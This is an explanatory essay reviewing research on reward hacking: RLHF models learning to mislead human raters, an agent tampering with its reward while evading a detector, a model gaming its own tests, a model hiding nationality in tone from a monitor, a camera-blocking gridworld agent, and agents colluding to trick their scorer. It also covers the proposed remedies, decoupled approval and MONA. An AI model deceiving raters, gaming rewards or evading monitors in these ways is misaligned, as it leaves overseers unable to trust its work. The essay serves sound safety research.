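*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show that ordinary training on human preferences teaches models to mislead the people who check their work. The team trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. After training, people approved more of the work, although hardly more of it was correct. The table shows how often people approved wrong work.

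| Task and source of reward | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, with a reward model of general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues also trained models on a reward for being correct. Those models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the original rewards caused the problem.

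In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found a simpler flaw. The software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text. The reward model received none of the story. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

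Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the second row of the table with the full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. In another run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed near chance as the reward rose, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen. They attribute the original fall entirely to the missing text, but this run is evidence against that, because the text was still missing and accuracy didn't fall. The missing text does explain why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly.

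In a response published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team says that cutting text is common in popular training software. They withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check long documents. This setup may be realistic for some developers, but it makes the experiment weak evidence about training in which the model and the reward model can see the information they need.

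Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. Its participants could read the full story, yet they approved more of the model's wrong answers after its training. So a plain error in the training feedback seems to have reinforced a style of argument that then misled real people. The programming result is less clear because the software cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, and nobody has retrained the model without that fault. Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

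### Detecting manipulation or removing its reward

To avoid rewarding harmful replies, Williams and colleagues had another language model remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Adding ordinary safety examples worked less well. Even when they made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful encouragement in the therapy conversations, though they improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.

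*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in a 3D game where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks records the agent's feedback, and the agent can change the record by pushing the blocks. When the researchers added a detector that punished tampering, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time. It tampered without triggering the detector's shutdown in 46% of episodes.

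Their own remedy, **decoupled approval**, doesn't require anyone to notice the tampering. Suppose Ruth would honestly rate sweeping at 8 and pressing a button at 0, but pressing it adds 100 to the next rating her robot receives. If she rates the action the robot has just taken, sweeping earns 8 and pressing the button earns 100, so training favours the button.

With decoupled approval, the robot uses the same policy to pick two actions independently. It carries out one and asks Ruth to rate the other. Suppose it picks sweeping and the button equally often. Whichever action it asks about, there is a 50% chance that it has just pressed the button, so the button adds 50 to the rating on average. Sweeping therefore gets an average rating of 8 + 50 = 58 and the button gets 0 + 50 = 50, so training favours sweeping.

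In the version based on policy gradients, each training step changes the agent's settings by

α × (δ(k) + c) × (the direction that makes k more likely),

where k is the action the agent asks about, δ(k) is the honest rating, c is the amount added by tampering and α is the step size, as in REINFORCE. Making one action more likely makes others less likely, and these directions average to zero when the agent draws k from its own policy. Since c depends on the action the agent took and not on k, its effect cancels on average.

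This proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. If the button adds 100 only to ratings of pressing the button, pressing it gets an average rating of 50 and sweeping gets 8. Training then favours pressing the button, unless the robot initially presses it less than 8% of the time. Uesato and colleagues admit that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect that the method can still work if tampering is rare enough.

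In the apple game, the results were as follows. The two approval methods in the table both use policy gradients.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on recorded rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training on rewards the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

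The agent in the bottom row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is presumably accidental, and the agent trained with decoupled approval tampered no more often. But tampering had already fallen from 78% to 18% before decoupling, when the researchers switched to approval and trained the agent to consider only its next action. They also generated the approval with a network trained on the true rewards, and the designer of a real system wouldn't have those rewards.

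Decoupling would probably do little to reduce flattery. A rater has to read a proposed reply to judge it, so a flattering reply can sway the rater even if the chatbot never sends it to anyone else. The proof excludes this case, in which a reply raises its own rating.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Training an agent to consider only its next action is also the basis of **MONA**, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action by the rewards that follow it,

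r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ gives less weight to later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace this with r₁ + A, where A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step.

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Simple tests and thorough ones both earn 1 for being correct, but the program will earn 1 on the simple tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. With γ equal to 1, ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours simple tests by 2 to 1.6. MONA scores the test-writing step separately, so neither kind of test has an advantage unless the overseer also values thoroughness.

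Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which they told to write incorrect solutions so that it had room to improve. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests, along with programs that passed them but did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. When trained with MONA on the same rewards, the model received less reward but wrote programs that did better on the held-back tests.

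In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers had invented data in which nationality always predicted the correct decision. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through its tone. The correct decision for English applicants was rejection, and the model described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When the model was trained with MONA instead, changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions.

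This behaviour fits a reinforced habit better than a plan to evade the monitor, which penalised any mention of nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the model still hid the nationality in its tone, which evading a penalty can't explain. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality and that this tendency shaped what it learned.

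They also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. But it can still gain by influencing how much approval its current action receives, for example by making a bad action look promising. MONA therefore doesn't prevent sycophancy within a single reply, which was enough to get positive feedback in Williams and colleagues' therapy conversations. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues more generally that weaker optimisation doesn't fix an unreliable reward.

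MONA also fails if approval depends on what happens next. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. This is a problem for one of the fixes OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Later ratings may reveal harm that an immediate thumbs-up misses, but they also reward a model for changing the user in the meantime. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but their training was unstable at that length, so this is weak evidence about better methods.

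Farquhar and colleagues' last experiment is a gridworld in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirms from the published data, without a new training run, that ordinary training led to camera-blocking in 91.5% of cases and MONA with perfect approval led to it in none.

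Heath's new experiments replaced perfect approval with approval that a model had learned from examples. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. The agent may have learned too little to discover how to cheat, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

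### Telling the explanations apart

Of the three explanations, a reinforced habit fits most of these results, as Turner's view of reward would predict, although faulty feedback often produced the habit. The evidence for planning is more ambiguous. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the model often appeared willing to deceive users, supposedly for their own good. But it had not written out its reasoning during training, and it sometimes misread a user's details to justify the harmful advice. It may therefore have been justifying a reply that training had already made likely. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research into more capable agents. These agents worked together over several days to trick the program that scored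 them into accepting cheats.

Two tests together could distinguish between the explanations. The first would show some raters the model's answers with its arguments or encouragement, and others the answers alone. If both groups made the same mistakes, the model's presentation would not be the cause.

For the second test, researchers would stop the training and tell the model about a new rater with different tastes, such as one who gives lower ratings to encouragement even when the user wants it. A model that plans for ratings should change its replies at once, while one that acts from habit should keep replying the same way until it is trained further. The researchers would also have to give the description to a copy of the model from before the feedback training, because any chatbot may adapt to what it is told about its reader. Only a bigger change in the trained model than in the earlier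 copy would suggest planning for ratings.

| Explanation | Raters who see only the bare answers | Trained model told about a new rater |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error in the feedback | Make the same mistakes | Keeps giving the old replies |
| Reinforced habit | Make fewer mistakes | Keeps giving the old replies |
| Planned manipulation | Make fewer mistakes | Switches to what the new rater likes |

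The second test could provide stronger evidence for planning than against it, because a model that kept giving its old replies might not believe the description. Williams and colleagues' therapy conversations would suit this test because their model already treats two kinds of user differently. Researchers could describe a user as easily convinced but say that the new rater rewards frank advice, then see whether the model responds to the old cue or to the new rater's preference.
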